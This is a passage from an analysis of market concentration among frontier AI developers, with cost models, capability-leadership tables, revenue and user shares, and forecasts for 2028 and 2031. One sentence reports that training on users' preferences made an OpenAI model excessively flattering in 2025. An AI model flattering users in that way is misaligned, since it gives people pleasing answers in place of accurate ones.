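F is much harder to estimate. If it were only the cost of one final training run, say $1 billion, the market could support 105 frontier developers. But developers also pay for experiments, failed runs, data and researchers. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*), so its costs were about $17.6 billion. If 40 percent of revenue went on running its models,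 its other costs were about $43 billion a year. With F at that level, the market could support only 2.4 developers.

Some of the $43 billion pays for sales staff and expensive short-term computing contracts, and a firm with Anthropic's revenue can afford to spend more than it needs to. A middle guess of $20 billion gives a limit of about five developers. There are also about five large American developers, but the guess is too rough for the match to mean much.

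If revenue multiplies by r each year and costs by c, the limit after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × (r / c)ᵗ

The table starts from 5.25 developers and shows the limit two years later. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) supplies the lowest of the three rates of cost growth. It assumes that each year training runs use 2.5 times as much computation and chips provide 25 percent more computation per dollar, so costs about double. The other two are Epoch AI's estimates for the periods since 2016 and since 2020.

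| Annual revenue growth | Costs grow 2-fold a year | Costs grow 2.4-fold | Costs grow 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11.8 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| 2-fold | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The extreme cases in the table are unlikely to last. If revenue tripled twice, it would pass $1.5 trillion, and if costs grew 3.5-fold twice, each developer would need $245 billion a year. Costs can't outgrow revenue for long either, because investors eventually stop covering the difference. When that happens, some developers slow down and others leave the market. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that rising costs were an important reason for all three deals.

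The formula also assumes that prices don't fall when more developers enter. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) analyzes the opposite extreme, in which every provider has the same technology and competes only on price. If two enter, competition eliminates the profits on both their products, and each loses its whole development cost. So in equilibrium at most one enters, however large the market is. Real developers avoid this partly because their models differ. A shortage of chips probably helps too, since a developer with no spare capacity gains little by undercutting a rival.

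Prices seem to recover only part of the rise in training costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) includes a regression of prices on training costs, which implies that a model that cost ten times as much to train sells for about 2.7 times as much. To bring in ten times the revenue, its developer would have to sell 3.7 times as much usage. So most of the revenue growth required in the table has to come from people using AI more.

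### Chips and cloud companies

Even a well-funded company may not reach the frontier if nobody has enough chips to sell. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, January 2026) still identified computing power as the most significant bottleneck. Search engines and social networks also needed data centers, but a student could start Facebook without a large supply of the world's best chips. The shortage of chips lowers turnover among the leading AI developers.

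Ties to cloud companies have a more mixed effect. By late 2024, Microsoft had provided close to $14 billion to OpenAI and become its exclusive cloud supplier. Google's parent company and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that such ties may increase concentration, as may circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products.

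Developers' ties to cloud companies make it harder for an outsider to join the leading group. They also make it easier for the leader to lose first place, because the cloud companies fund competing developers. Anthropic was backed by two of them when it overtook OpenAI in revenue. In search, by contrast, the richest partner, Apple, had a contract with the incumbent. These ties are also a risk for developers, because a cloud company can build its own models. Korinek and Vipra noted that Microsoft was already doing so and could use its control of OpenAI's computing supply against OpenAI.

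### Weak network effects and several suppliers at once

In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) identified three conditions that had helped a few firms take over the search and social network markets, and found all three largely missing in AI.

Most people use AI tools alone, so a user of ChatGPT gains little when a friend joins. Feedback from users is also weaker, because a long conversation with a chatbot is much harder to learn from than a click on a search result, which Google can use automatically. Every answer also takes costly computation, so developers charge for their better models. This gives a newcomer the chance to offer a lower price, which was impossible against Google's free search engine.

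Goldstein and Salib go further on data, arguing that the best models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its developer reinforces the reasoning that worked. This requires well-designed problems more than a large number of users. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, as it did in 2025 when it made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering.

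Business customers also tend to use more than one developer. Asoni and colleagues surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, nearly 90 percent said their organizations used generative AI, and the vast majority of those organizations had more than one supplier. Counting suppliers can overstate how widely customers spread their use, because a company that gives one developer 95 percent of its spending and another 5 percent still counts as having two. Three of the four researchers had also advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on antitrust questions about AI, and one of the four, Farronato, joined an Anthropic advisory council after the data were collected.

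Still, frontier AI's lack of network effects is hard to dispute and is probably its biggest difference from social networks and operating systems. People can try a different model without first persuading their friends, or thousands of software developers, to move. Other things being equal, the leading company should change more often than it did in those markets once they had settled.

### Copying the leader and the commodity argument

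A follower can catch up for less than the leader spent. One way is distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers and saves the follower much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek cited research showing that models trained this way copied a strong model's performance on general questions but not its breadth and depth. *Memory Scarcity* now treats distillation as one of the main reasons that matching earlier capability is getting cheaper. In its scenario for 2030, a frontier training run costs $18 billion to $38 billion, while matching a good earlier model costs about $5 million.

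Followers can skip even more of the work by starting from an open-weight model, which someone else has already trained. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, and that the number of language-model developers rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. A user's bill may not fall nearly as fast as prices, because agents process far more text per task than chatbots do.

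People also carry knowledge from one developer to another. Skilled researchers are scarce and want to work where the computing power is, which favors the leaders. But departing staff can take more of a frontier developer's advantage with them than Microsoft's engineers could. Microsoft's main advantage in PCs was tens of thousands of Windows programs, while a frontier developer's consists much more of unpublished methods that its staff know. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and by 2025 investors were reportedly valuing startups led by two other former OpenAI executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, in the tens of billions of dollars.

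Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, conclude from this kind of catching up that competition quickly turns each advance into a commodity, which many suppliers sell at close to cost. They argue that training costs are small compared with the revenue a model can bring in, and cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. Their main example is V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained in late 2024 for just over $5 million. It far outperformed the version of GPT-4 that had cost OpenAI $100 million. A leader can then charge monopoly prices only for things that no open-weight model can do.

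The DeepSeek V3 example shows less than Goldstein and Salib claim. V3 appeared about 21 months after GPT-4, yet their summary says it is cheap to match the best model within six months. If costs halve every eight months, waiting six months saves only about 40 percent. The rest of the saving would have to come from distillation, published research, or the follower's skill. The $5 million figure also excludes the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work. That is a good answer about the cost of matching V3, but a follower trying to match this year's best model may still have to do expensive research of its own.

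The commodity argument also can't be true of the frontier. If the best models were perfect commodities, no developer could recover its training costs, and the market would end up with one supplier or none. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with two ping-pong ball factories that must both sell at marginal cost and so never recover the cost of their buildings. In their account, the frontier stays competitive because models differ in personality and skills, and because a new model earns good profits for a few months before others match it.

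So last year's capability can be a commodity while a few firms still control the best models. Goldstein and Salib's own scenario for 2045 has four leading AI companies, each earning $10 trillion a year at a profit margin of 1 percent. Prices would be competitive, but the leading group might not have changed. Distillation and open weights raise turnover just behind the frontier and let more firms get close enough to compete for a place in the leading group. But they can't by themselves put a follower in first place, because a follower needs a stronger model to copy.

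### Whether switching is getting harder

The easy switching of 2025 may not last. A chatbot that remembers a user's work, family and preferences gives better answers, and the user may lose that history by leaving. Switching is harder for companies that connect agents to their files and internal software, because they have to set up permissions again and retest everything with the new model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that customized software and stored data already make many large companies dependent on one provider, even though the market has several. But it also reports that more companies now put routing software between their applications and the models, which lets them send work to a different provider without rewriting the applications.

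The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes that established platforms also keep users by building AI into their own products, while newcomers look for distribution wherever they can get it. Google can put Gemini in front of people who use its email and search engine, which resembles the default placement that protected Google search. Korinek and Vipra point out that flat monthly subscriptions also help firms keep customers, because paying for a second subscription feels wasteful to someone who already has one.

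Nobody seems to have measured how much any of this has raised switching costs. The survey by Asoni and colleagues came before agents were in wide use, and *The Inference Bottleneck* assumes dependence on one provider to study its effects. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, which suggests that switching costs were too low to protect the leader in 2026, although much of Anthropic's growth may have come from new spending.

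Agents could also make it easier to switch developers. Moving a company's software to another developer's model might once have taken programmers weeks, but an agent that can do a day's programming unaided can do much of that work. Agents can't move a user's stored memory, however, if the provider refuses to export it. The risk of lock-in therefore looks greater for ordinary chatbot users than for businesses that own their data. If memory does tie people to one service, the leaders of the consumer market could stay the same while those of the business market keep changing.

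### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described a feedback loop in which AI models help develop their successors. A developer whose models do a growing share of its research might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. None of the older markets had anything quite like this. Google used its search engine to collect data that improved search, but its engineers still wrote each new version.

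The effect of AI on the leader's advantage depends mainly on how much more it speeds up the leader's research than its rivals'. If the leader's research moves 20 percent faster than the runner-up's, its lead grows by 2.4 months a year, measured at the runner-up's pace. A speed-up that everyone shares shortens leads. If AI doubles the speed of both developers, for example, the runner-up can cover in three months a gap that used to take six.

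Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

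Google DeepMind gave a much calmer account the same autumn. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed the result to more computing power and organizational investment.

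Both accounts can be accurate, because Anthropic measured how much work its models did and Google measured results. If writing code takes 30 percent of research time, making it instant speeds up research by only 43 percent. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. A steady index is also weaker evidence against the feedback loop than it seems, since each advance may be harder than the last and progress might have slowed without AI's help.

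Google's account may have changed within weeks. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer models than the October report covered, or using a looser standard.

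Neither company has shown that AI helps it more than it helps its rivals. As long as developers sell their best models, any such advantage is short-lived, because competitors can buy tools nearly as good. If a developer kept its best model for internal use, rivals could neither use it for their own research nor distill it. The developer's lead might then grow without showing up in comparisons of public models.

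## Who has led frontier AI from 2020 to December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have traded first place in capability since 2023. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, but ChatGPT has remained the most popular chatbot since its release in late 2022. The leader changes at very different speeds on these three measures, so each needs its own turnover rate.

### First place in capability

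Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, set by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 to show which developer had the highest-scoring released model at each date.

| Developer in first place | From | Model that took the lead | Points above previous leader | Days in first place |
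|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | o1-mini | 6.6 | 200 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
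| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 65 by August 13 |

The lead changed nine times in 3.4 years, or 2.6 times a year. The older technology markets had only 0.14 changes a year in their early phase, but that figure counts a change only if the new leader stayed ahead for about a year. None of the nine AI changes has met that standard so far. OpenAI led on 82 percent of all days. It lost first place four times and regained it within 12 weeks each time. Its fifth loss, in June 2026, will count only if Anthropic stays ahead until mid-2027, apart from brief interruptions.

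Most of the margins are also small. Epoch AI gives nearly every score a 90 percent range, and in eight of the nine changes of leader, the two models are too close for those ranges to separate them. The exception is September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by almost seven points. Overlapping ranges make it hard to say which model was ahead, though they don't prove that the two were equal. The latest change also depends on which version of the scores one uses. An earlier version from Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5, at 161.3 to 161.0.

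Models have held the lead for less time since GPT-4. Seventeen have led since then, typically for about seven weeks each, and none for as long as 100 days. Eight of the 17 were OpenAI models that replaced another OpenAI model in first place.

The evidence for the years before 2023 is much weaker, because Epoch AI's public index doesn't cover them. OpenAI probably led when it released GPT-3 in mid-2020. DeepMind's Gopher, published in December 2021, and Google's PaLM, published the following April, beat GPT-3 on most published tests. If Google, which owned DeepMind, led from then until GPT-4 came out, there have been two lasting changes of leader since mid-2020, or about 0.3 a year. But OpenAI kept improving GPT-3 in 2022, so it may never have fallen clearly behind.

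After August 2026 the lead became even harder to assign. In a rival index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, first place went from Anthropic to Google and back within three weeks. On October 27 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57, while Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, 2026). Anthropic's November model, Claude Fable 5.2, then took first place with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). By November 17 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

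Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two models also took the top two places on Epoch AI's index. Other tests had different winners. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, although it did badly at software engineering. Anthropic's models came first on four of the nine component tests in Artificial Analysis' October index, OpenAI's on two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's on one each.

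### How far behind the others are

The next table lists each developer's best model on Epoch AI's index as of mid-August 2026. The last column shows how many months passed between another developer first reaching the same score and that model's release.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0 |
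| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 6.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro 0813 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 10.5 | 7 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 12.3 | 9 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.0 | 16 |

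These gaps can close quickly. Google was about five months behind in August, partly because its newest model came from its cheaper Flash line. Eleven weeks later, it had the top model on Artificial Analysis' index.

Eight developers, including the leader, were within ten points of first place in mid-August 2024. The number had fallen to four by the end of that year, after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its rivals needed several months to build their own. The number was seven in mid-August 2025 and eight in mid-August 2026.

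Reasoning models also sped up the frontier's progress from six points a year to 14. Ten points represented about 20 months of progress in mid-2024 but represents less than nine months now. The group is no bigger than it was two years earlier, but its members are much closer together in time.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found similar crowding in ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes are turned into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding wasn't just a result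 of a few developers entering more models.

They also found that developers improved most where they had been weakest. In a category such as coding or math, a developer that trailed the best rival by 10 points more than another developer did typically improved by about 5 points more with its next model. Some strengths still lasted for years, so developers are becoming similar in overall quality faster than in individual categories.

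The OECD also considers price, and counts a developer as on the frontier if nobody offers a better model for the same money. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and they typically stay for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language models also rose from 22 to 453 and the number of developers making them from 9 to 47, but most of these developers are far from first place in capability.

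Some of the crowding may come from the tests. If most models answer everyday questions well, voters can't tell them apart. In its October index, Artificial Analysis put 60 percent of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train for directly. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points on the old index to 12 on the new one. Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models, so they may also be further behind than they appear.

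### Where the Chinese developers stand

Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 onward came from an American company. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models since January 2026, it reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because the frontier has recently taken about seven months to gain eight points.

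Epoch AI also cites evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, so the real gap may be larger. Artificial Analysis' results are consistent with this. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one test of work in a computer terminal, but it scored 37 percent on a hard exam of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 68 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34 percent on scientific research tasks, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra.

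Moonshot had not yet released that model's parameters. The best downloadable models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32 overall, which was 26 points below the leader and also below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Chinese developers therefore seem to be about half a year behind on widely used tests and further behind on private tests of science and knowledge.

They also train with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to train V4 Pro, released in April 2026. OpenAI used roughly seven times as many for GPT-5, and xAI about fifty times as many for Grok 4, although Epoch AI calls both estimates speculative. V4 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5, which was eight months older. Followers can often nearly match an earlier model with a fraction of the computation, so this result is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek could overtake the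 leader if it had the same resources.

Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu, compared with 33 percent for American developers. Their share of AI revenue is much smaller, and it is a better sign of their position in the whole market because OpenRouter makes it easy to send routine work to a cheap model.

### Who has the users

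ChatGPT had almost the entire consumer market at first and still has the largest share. OpenAI put ChatGPT's share of American use at about 85 percent in December 2024. Google's figures for March 2025, which include Meta AI, imply about 70 percent. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, says ChatGPT still dominates but its lead is shrinking dramatically. He gives no figures but points to Google's reach through its search engine and phones.

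Four years without a change of leader is weak evidence that the consumer market has settled. At the early-phase rate of 0.14 changes a year, the chance of no change in four years is 57 percent. Under the five-year rule used for the older markets, chatbots will not count as settled until late 2027.

Software developers spread their work more widely among AI developers than chatbot users do, and the spread is growing. Raman and colleagues found that the effective number of AI developers on OpenRouter, meaning the number of equal-sized developers that would give the same concentration, was 2.7 times as high in August 2026 as in January 2025. Akimitsu's index for July 2026 is equivalent to an effective number of 8.7, so the number in January 2025 was probably a little over three, which corresponds to an HHI of about 3,100. Concentration has probably fallen less outside OpenRouter, because OpenRouter's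 customers want a choice of models.

### Who has the revenue

Anthropic went from far behind OpenAI in revenue to ahead of it within a year. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in $1.4 billion, according to Fortune's article on Anthropic's securities filing, while OpenAI was averaging over $3 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Pejic, and both were growing by roughly half each quarter. At that pace, Anthropic would have been ahead in the second quarter too, by about $11 billion to $7 billion.

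Anthropic books the full price of sales made through cloud platforms as revenue, which exaggerates its lead. But this would explain the whole third-quarter gap only if about 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue belonged to its cloud partners. Anthropic therefore probably did take the lead, though less than a year ago.

It came mostly from businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that the company receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on using language models through their own software, nearly double OpenAI's share. Pejic quotes the figure and adds that it understates Google's share, because Google sells much of its AI to businesses in larger packages.

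Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, doesn't have that conflict of interest, and its data show a much closer contest. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that 41 percent of Ramp's customers used Anthropic in May 2026 and 39 percent used OpenAI. By July, Anthropic had almost 44 percent and OpenAI about 40. Then OpenAI began growing faster. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, suggested that OpenAI's new products appealed to software developers, while Anthropic's Fable model suffered from its high price and strict data-storage terms. Kitson doesn't report that OpenAI regained first place.

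Ramp counts paying customers, so a company that spends $50 a month has the same weight as one that spends $5 million. That may be why Anthropic's lead looks much smaller in Ramp's data than in revenue. The sample covers more than 70,000 American organizations, many of them technology firms, and leaves out large companies that use other expense systems.

Many businesses that pay for AI appear to use more than one supplier. Nearly 56 percent of Ramp's customers paid for some AI service in July. If the 44 and 40 percent are also shares of all its customers, at least 28 percent paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is half of those paying for any AI.

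Anthropic listed its shares late in 2026. The listing and a private placement together raised $107 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That would cover about two and a half years of Anthropic's spending at its recent rate, excluding the cost of running its models. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, according to Pejic. Since Anthropic lost $567 million, that would put OpenAI's loss at nearly $14 billion, more than its revenue, although the two firms' accounts aren't fully comparable.

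Pejic concludes that only Anthropic and Google are still in the race, based on a forecast that OpenAI will find it hard to raise money on good terms. OpenAI's position in late 2026 doesn't yet support that forecast, since the company had the second-best model on Artificial Analysis' index, the best on GDPx, and revenue of about $40 billion a year.

### Who joined the leading group and who dropped out

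The leading groups in this table for the end of 2024 and for August 2026 are the developers within ten points of first place on Epoch AI's index. The two earlier groups are less certain because they are judgments based on the models developers had published or were building.

| Date | Leading group | Joined since the previous date | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Facebook | – | – |
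| End of 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Meta (formerly Facebook), Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Meta |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Meta | Moonshot, Alibaba, SpaceXAI, and Meta again | None |

Only OpenAI and Google appear at all four dates. Anthropic, founded in 2021, belonged to the group by the end of 2022, although it didn't release its first Claude model until March 2023. Microsoft came to rely on OpenAI's models instead of competing with them.

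Meta's position has changed the most. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 was within about a point of first place, but by August 2025 its best model was 17 points behind. Meta returned to the leading group in April 2026 with Muse Spark, six points behind the leader. Mistral was 2.5 points from first place in July 2024, but it has not recovered as Meta did.

xAI, founded in 2023, has come closer to first place than any other developer outside the top three. Its Grok 4 was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best model in July 2025. As SpaceXAI, it was six points behind a year later.

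Starting from the end of 2024 exaggerates how much the leading group has grown, because OpenAI had just pulled ahead with reasoning models. Mid-August 2024 is a fairer starting point. Eight developers were within ten points then, and six of them still were two years later. Microsoft and Mistral had dropped out, and Moonshot and xAI had replaced them. Each member therefore had roughly a one-in-eight chance of dropping out each year.

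OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only developers to have led frontier AI since GPT-4, and none of them has fallen more than ten points behind since mid-2024. People often say that first place changes constantly but the leading group hardly changes, which is accurate for these three. Turnover is higher among the firms just below them, and two of the other five developers in the August 2024 group had dropped out two years later. First place looks more stable if a change of leader counts only when the new leader stays ahead for a year, because until 2026 OpenAI always regained the lead within three months.

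## Estimating concentration among developers in 2028 and 2031

A developer's chances of keeping first place in frontier AI and of staying in the leading group need separate estimates. Turnover rates from older technology markets help with the first estimate, but they cover only the market leader, so AI's own short record is the better guide to who stays in the leading group.

### Keeping first place

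Let q be the probability that frontier AI is already in its settled phase. With the rates from the older markets, 50 percent for an early phase and 97 percent for a settled one, a leader's chance of lasting five years is

P(5) = 0.50(1 − q) + 0.97q

Over the two years to the end of 2028, the two chances are 76 and 99 percent. The last column of the table uses 36 percent, the lowest early-phase estimate, instead of 50 percent.

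| q | Two years | Five years | Five years, lowest early-phase estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 59% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 74% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 88% | 85% |

The formula assumes the market stays in one phase. If AI is in its early phase now but settles at the end of 2028, the leader's chance of still leading after five years is about 75 percent instead of 50.

Frontier AI's age suggests a low q. The early phases of the older markets lasted seven to 11 years, while frontier AI is four years old counting from ChatGPT and six counting from GPT-3. At that age, none of the four older markets had had its last change of leader. A common rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the count, which turns zero out of four into one out of six, or a q of about 0.17.

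ChatGPT has led consumer use for four years. The chance of that happening was 98 percent in a settled market and 57 percent in an early one. Updating on this evidence with Bayes' rule raises q, the probability that the market is settled, from 0.17 to about 0.25. Users' habits and the memories ChatGPT stores about them could justify a higher figure, because both discourage switching.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, which shows that the market was unsettled until 2026, but that may have been the last change of leader. Four of the five changes of leader in the older markets were final, and all four came when the market was at least seven years old. The exception was MySpace, which passed Friendster after only two or three years and then lost the lead itself.

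Since GPT-4, no new leader in capability has stayed ahead for a year, though Anthropic might. Claude Opus 4.8 had overtaken GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index by the time of the talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, first. Google interrupted Anthropic's lead only briefly in the autumn.

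q is lower for AI because frontier developers have much less of the protection that kept leaders in place in the settled markets. A reasonable q is 0.1 to 0.3 for capability and revenue, and 0.3 to 0.5 for consumer use. With these values, the chance that the present leader is still first at the end of 2031 is 55 to 64 percent for capability and revenue, and 64 to 74 percent for consumer use. For capability, I lean toward the lowest early-phase estimate, which gives 42 to 54 percent, because narrow leads tend to be lost first and Anthropic was only about three points ahead of OpenAI in November.

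These figures ignore swaps that last less than a year, so they are of little use for predicting who will be first on a particular day. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked which developer would top LM Arena's text ranking on November 13, 2026. About ten months ahead, its forecasters gave their favorite, Google, only a 41 percent chance. On a similar question with three to four months to go, the site's forecasters favored Anthropic, at 34 percent. That question had apparently been open for only a day, so few people may have answered it.

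*Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written in January by the forecasting company FutureSearch, predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year. It ranked five developers on model quality, data, computing power, talent and automated research. Google had the best average rank and Anthropic came last on data and computing power, but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and automated research. The prediction was right on Artificial Analysis' index. One correct choice among three developers that started almost level is weak evidence of forecasting skill, though it suggests that computing power alone is a poor guide to next year's leader.

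### Staying in the leading group

Of the eight developers within ten points of first place on Epoch AI's index in August 2024, six were still there two years later. That gives a typical developer in this group a 75 percent chance of staying in it for two years and, at the same rate, a 49 percent chance of staying for five.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done better. All three were in the group at the end of 2022 and none has since dropped out on Epoch AI's measure, giving about 12 firm-years without an exit. Adding half an exit, as for the older markets, gives a rate of 0.042 exits per firm-year. At that rate, each firm has a 92 percent chance of staying in the group until the end of 2028 and an 81 percent chance of staying until the end of 2031. The chances that all three stay are 78 and 54 percent, if exits are independent.

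This is probably too optimistic. Choosing firms after they have lasted repeats the mistake of studying only famous markets, although *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) also names these three as the dominant model builders. The result also depends on the index. According to *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), six developers had a model scoring above 50 in July, when the leader had 60. Google was not one of them, so it was at least ten points behind the leader, yet it took first place on the same index in October.

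If the three leave at the typical member's rate, the chance that all of them stay is 42 percent through 2028 and 12 percent through 2031. I use a rate between the two, 0.075 a year, which gives 64 and 32 percent. At that rate, the chance that at least two remain at the end of 2031 is 77 percent.

In 2025, the investor Elad Gil named seven core developers in *AI Market Clarity*: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Five of them were in the leading group in August 2026. That group also included three Chinese developers, and Gil's core list had none.

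New developers are much more certain to join the frontier than current ones are to leave it. Moonshot and xAI joined between August 2024 and August 2026, a rate of about one a year. If that rate continues, the chance that no developer joins is 14 percent over two years and less than 1 percent over five.

### New laboratories

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six well-funded new companies will first have a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognized index or, for a company that doesn't release models, if credible reporting and expert assessment put it at that level. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the last column is roughly interpolated from them.

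| Laboratory | Raised so far | Computing power, end of 2028 (median) | First frontier model (median and range) | Chance by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | 0.29 GW | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) | 50% |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | 50% |
| Thinking Machines | over $2 billion | 0.9 GW | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | 50% |
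| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) | 25% |
| Discovery Loop | not yet closed | 0.21 GW | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | 20% |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | 0.028 GW | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) | 15% |

FutureSearch is scathing about these companies' prospects. Its main prediction is that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious. Even the best-equipped of them will have about one gigawatt, a tenth of what OpenAI's Stargate data centers are heading toward. If AI soon automates AI research, the developers with the best models and the most chips should be the first to achieve this, so investing in a new laboratory makes sense mainly if progress slows.

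Its own dates imply better prospects for the newcomers than that conclusion does. The chance that at least one of them reaches the top five by the end of 2031 is about 94 percent if the six forecasts are independent, and closer to 50 percent if they all depend on the same thing, such as whether progress slows. In either case, about two would get there on average.

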